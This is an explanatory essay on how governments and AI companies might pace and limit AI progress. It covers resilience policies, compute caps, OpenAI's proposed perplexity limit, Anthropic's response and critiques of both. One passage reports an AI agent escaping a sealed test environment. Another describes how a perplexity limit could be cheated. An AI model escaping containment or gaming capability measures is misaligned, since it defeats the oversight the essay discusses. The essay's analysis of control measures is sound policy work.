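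Building the safeguard faster helps a great deal. If it took 12 months instead of 24, horizons would grow about tenfold in that time at the faster rate, close to their growth over 24 months at the slower rate. AI might help engineers write and test a software safeguard that quickly, but it would probably do less to speed up a legislative vote.

Factory owners and inspectors had far longer to get used to electricity. Between 1899 and 1919, the share of American factory power from electric motors rose by only about five percentage points every two years. If an official had spent two years writing rules for factory wiring, most factories would have changed little in that time.

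That comparison exaggerates the difference, because time horizons measure performance and the share of motors measures adoption. Which measure to plan around depends on the safeguard. A program to retrain office workers can follow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. A defense against criminals who use AI to break into computers has to be ready soon after they can get a capable model, even if most companies have not yet found a use for it.

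### Plans if the difference is one of degree

If AI is only faster and more erratic than earlier technologies, the old ways of planning still work but need wider margins. At the two doubling times above, time horizons would grow 35-fold or 1,000-fold in three years. A school authority with a three-year plan should check it against both figures and against a slowdown, since neither trend is guaranteed to last.

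Planners can also try to respond to harms faster. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research into how criminals use AI, because the existing incident database depends on what journalists report. They sort proposals for resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and keep working, into four groups.

- **Society in general:** protect the free press and fair labor markets.
- **Capacity:** hire technical experts into government, require openness from developers of high-stakes AI, and teach the public about it.
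- **Defenses:** set up early-warning systems, require reports of harmful incidents, protect whistleblowers, and help defenders such as software developers to use AI.
- **Dispersed power:** encourage competition, including through open releases of models, and have several regulators instead of one.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies, which would help whatever happens with AI. They admit that dispersing power could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend dispersing it cautiously while preparing to change course. That advice is sensible for competition policy, which a government can revise, but much weaker for open releases, because a government can't take back models once they are released.

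Many of the defenses they favor need little foresight. Against fraudulent e-mails, for example, they would improve spam filters and browser warnings instead of trying to stop AI from writing e-mail. A filter can block a dangerous link whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

Commitments with a trigger can also work without a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far. An exchange can set one up without knowing why a price will fall. An equivalent for AI might require a company to guard its models more closely once they pass a test of hacking skill. As the 24-month example shows, the company would have to set that threshold well below the level it feared.

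### Limits set in advance

A trigger is less useful if superintelligence is unpredictable in a different way. Testers might then learn little from a system's behavior in earlier tests about what it would do once it was more capable, so they could not count on a warning. People who expect this want limits in place before systems become that capable.

Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computing power companies use to train and run AI, enforced by law and by security features in the chips. Developers would first have to report how much they use. Those who built systems combining high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would have some protection from such claims. He thinks this is feasible because only a few companies make the chips.

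A fixed cap on computing power becomes less restrictive as methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, as in Cotra's illustration, then after three years the same amount of computing can do what once took 27 times as much. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability steady.

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman would make the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They also disclosed that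 an AI agent had broken out of a sealed test environment in September, and that OpenAI responded by temporarily halting work on training and testing its strongest models.

The plan combines parts of both views. Companies would agree on a limit in advance, in line with the difference-in-kind view, but they would raise it step by step, on the assumption that they will learn enough from each step to judge the next.

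OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is a score for how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has N words, and the model gave probability pᵢ to the word that actually came at position i. Then

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),
perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) Better models have lower perplexity, so the agreed limit would be a minimum perplexity for every company's models.

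OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own scores a few days earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. But as Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as their statement, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is harsh, but it will be hard to refute until someone proposes a numerical limit.

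Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's own figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He wrote that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. He called pretraining loss an excellent research tool but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It is measured after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, so it does not reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches the model to solve problems and write code.

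Models with similar pretraining loss can differ greatly in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

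*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, examines a simple version of the proposal, in which companies, for at least a few months, stop training models with lower perplexity. It shows how a company could cheat. If a very capable model never used the letter Z, it would give a probability of zero to any text that contained one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's perplexity would be infinite and it would look hopeless. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

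Their other main concern is overhang, the progress that builds up unused behind a limit. Suppose a limit holds time horizons at 27 hours for a year, while research continues in secret at a pace that would have doubled them every 3.6 months. When the limit ends, horizons could jump to about 270 hours almost at once. The year would still have helped someone halfway through building a two-year safeguard, but anyone who had counted on seeing gradual change before acting would have no time to react. Larsen and colleagues think the delay is probably worth it, provided that a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply. They would prefer to limit research into better training methods as well. They also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a perplexity limit alone would not stop the acceleration.

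Another approach is to restrict the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. This requires defining that work, which Westover and Sheffield (2026) attempt in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let work that improves capabilities escape the limit, because companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their work.

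Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 30 percent in six weeks and 9 percent in 14 days. These pauses are short compared with a two-year safeguard, but Anthropic can make them without anyone else's agreement.

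### Measures that suit both views

Some measures are worth having under either view, though for different reasons.

| Measure | If AI differs in degree | If AI differs in kind |
|---|---|---|
| Regular tests of capability, with published results | People learn how fast they need to adapt | People learn how close they are to a limit |
| Better security for model weights | Criminals find it harder to steal a useful tool | Thieves can't take a model and develop it past the limit |
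| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Harms that nobody predicted come to light sooner | Outsiders hear about broken limits and early losses of control |
| Technical experts in government | Officials can revise rules as AI changes | Officials can check whether companies comply |

This agreement appears in published work. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* makes a case that AI will transform the world beyond recognition, probably within 50 years. It recommends monitoring progress and building "the institutional capacity to navigate change", which Narayanan and Kapoor could accept. *AI is not normal technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, although it rejects their reasons.

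The two views still conflict over open releases and limits on who may build powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think compromise will work on either issue. Concentrating AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would worsen the dangers they expect from ordinary AI, such as inequality and abuse of power.

### Preparing for something that does not come

If superintelligence never arrives or proves manageable, strict limits will have done harm. Patients might wait longer for treatments, and software developers might lack the tools to find security flaws before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if only a few companies are allowed to build advanced models, a flaw in one model will affect every product that relies on it. They compare this with the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many people used the same system.

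*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) raises further objections. It replies to a writer who thought that AI's economic effects so far looked normal but its risks did not, and who therefore supported restrictions on what companies can release. According to Downes, who does not really agree with the essay, it argues that such interventions restrict people on the basis of harms that have not happened, limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and bypass the normal processes of government. The first objection is weak when the harm would be permanent, because nobody could wait for it to happen before acting.

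Until 1970, American regulators reserved channels for television stations instead of giving them to mobile phones, and many of those stations never opened. If the reservation had come with an expiry date, someone would have had to justify keeping the channels empty. An expiry date would also limit the harm from a mistaken cap on AI, though it would be dangerous if the cap lapsed through neglect while the risk remained.

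Other preparations are cheaper to abandon. A government that hires computer security experts to deal with superintelligence can move them to protecting hospitals.

A precaution can also be right even though nothing happens. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a $50 billion disaster. It is worth buying, on average, if the chance of the disaster is above 2 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected saving is $2.5 billion, but 19 times out of 20 the disaster never comes and the money appears wasted. Hindsight bias is weaker for events that did not happen, but it can still make people remember the danger as smaller than it seemed at the time. Officials may make the opposite mistake and credit the safeguard with preventing a disaster that was never going to occur. If officials write down the probability, the expected loss and their reasons before they spend the money,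 later critics can judge the decision by what was known at the time.
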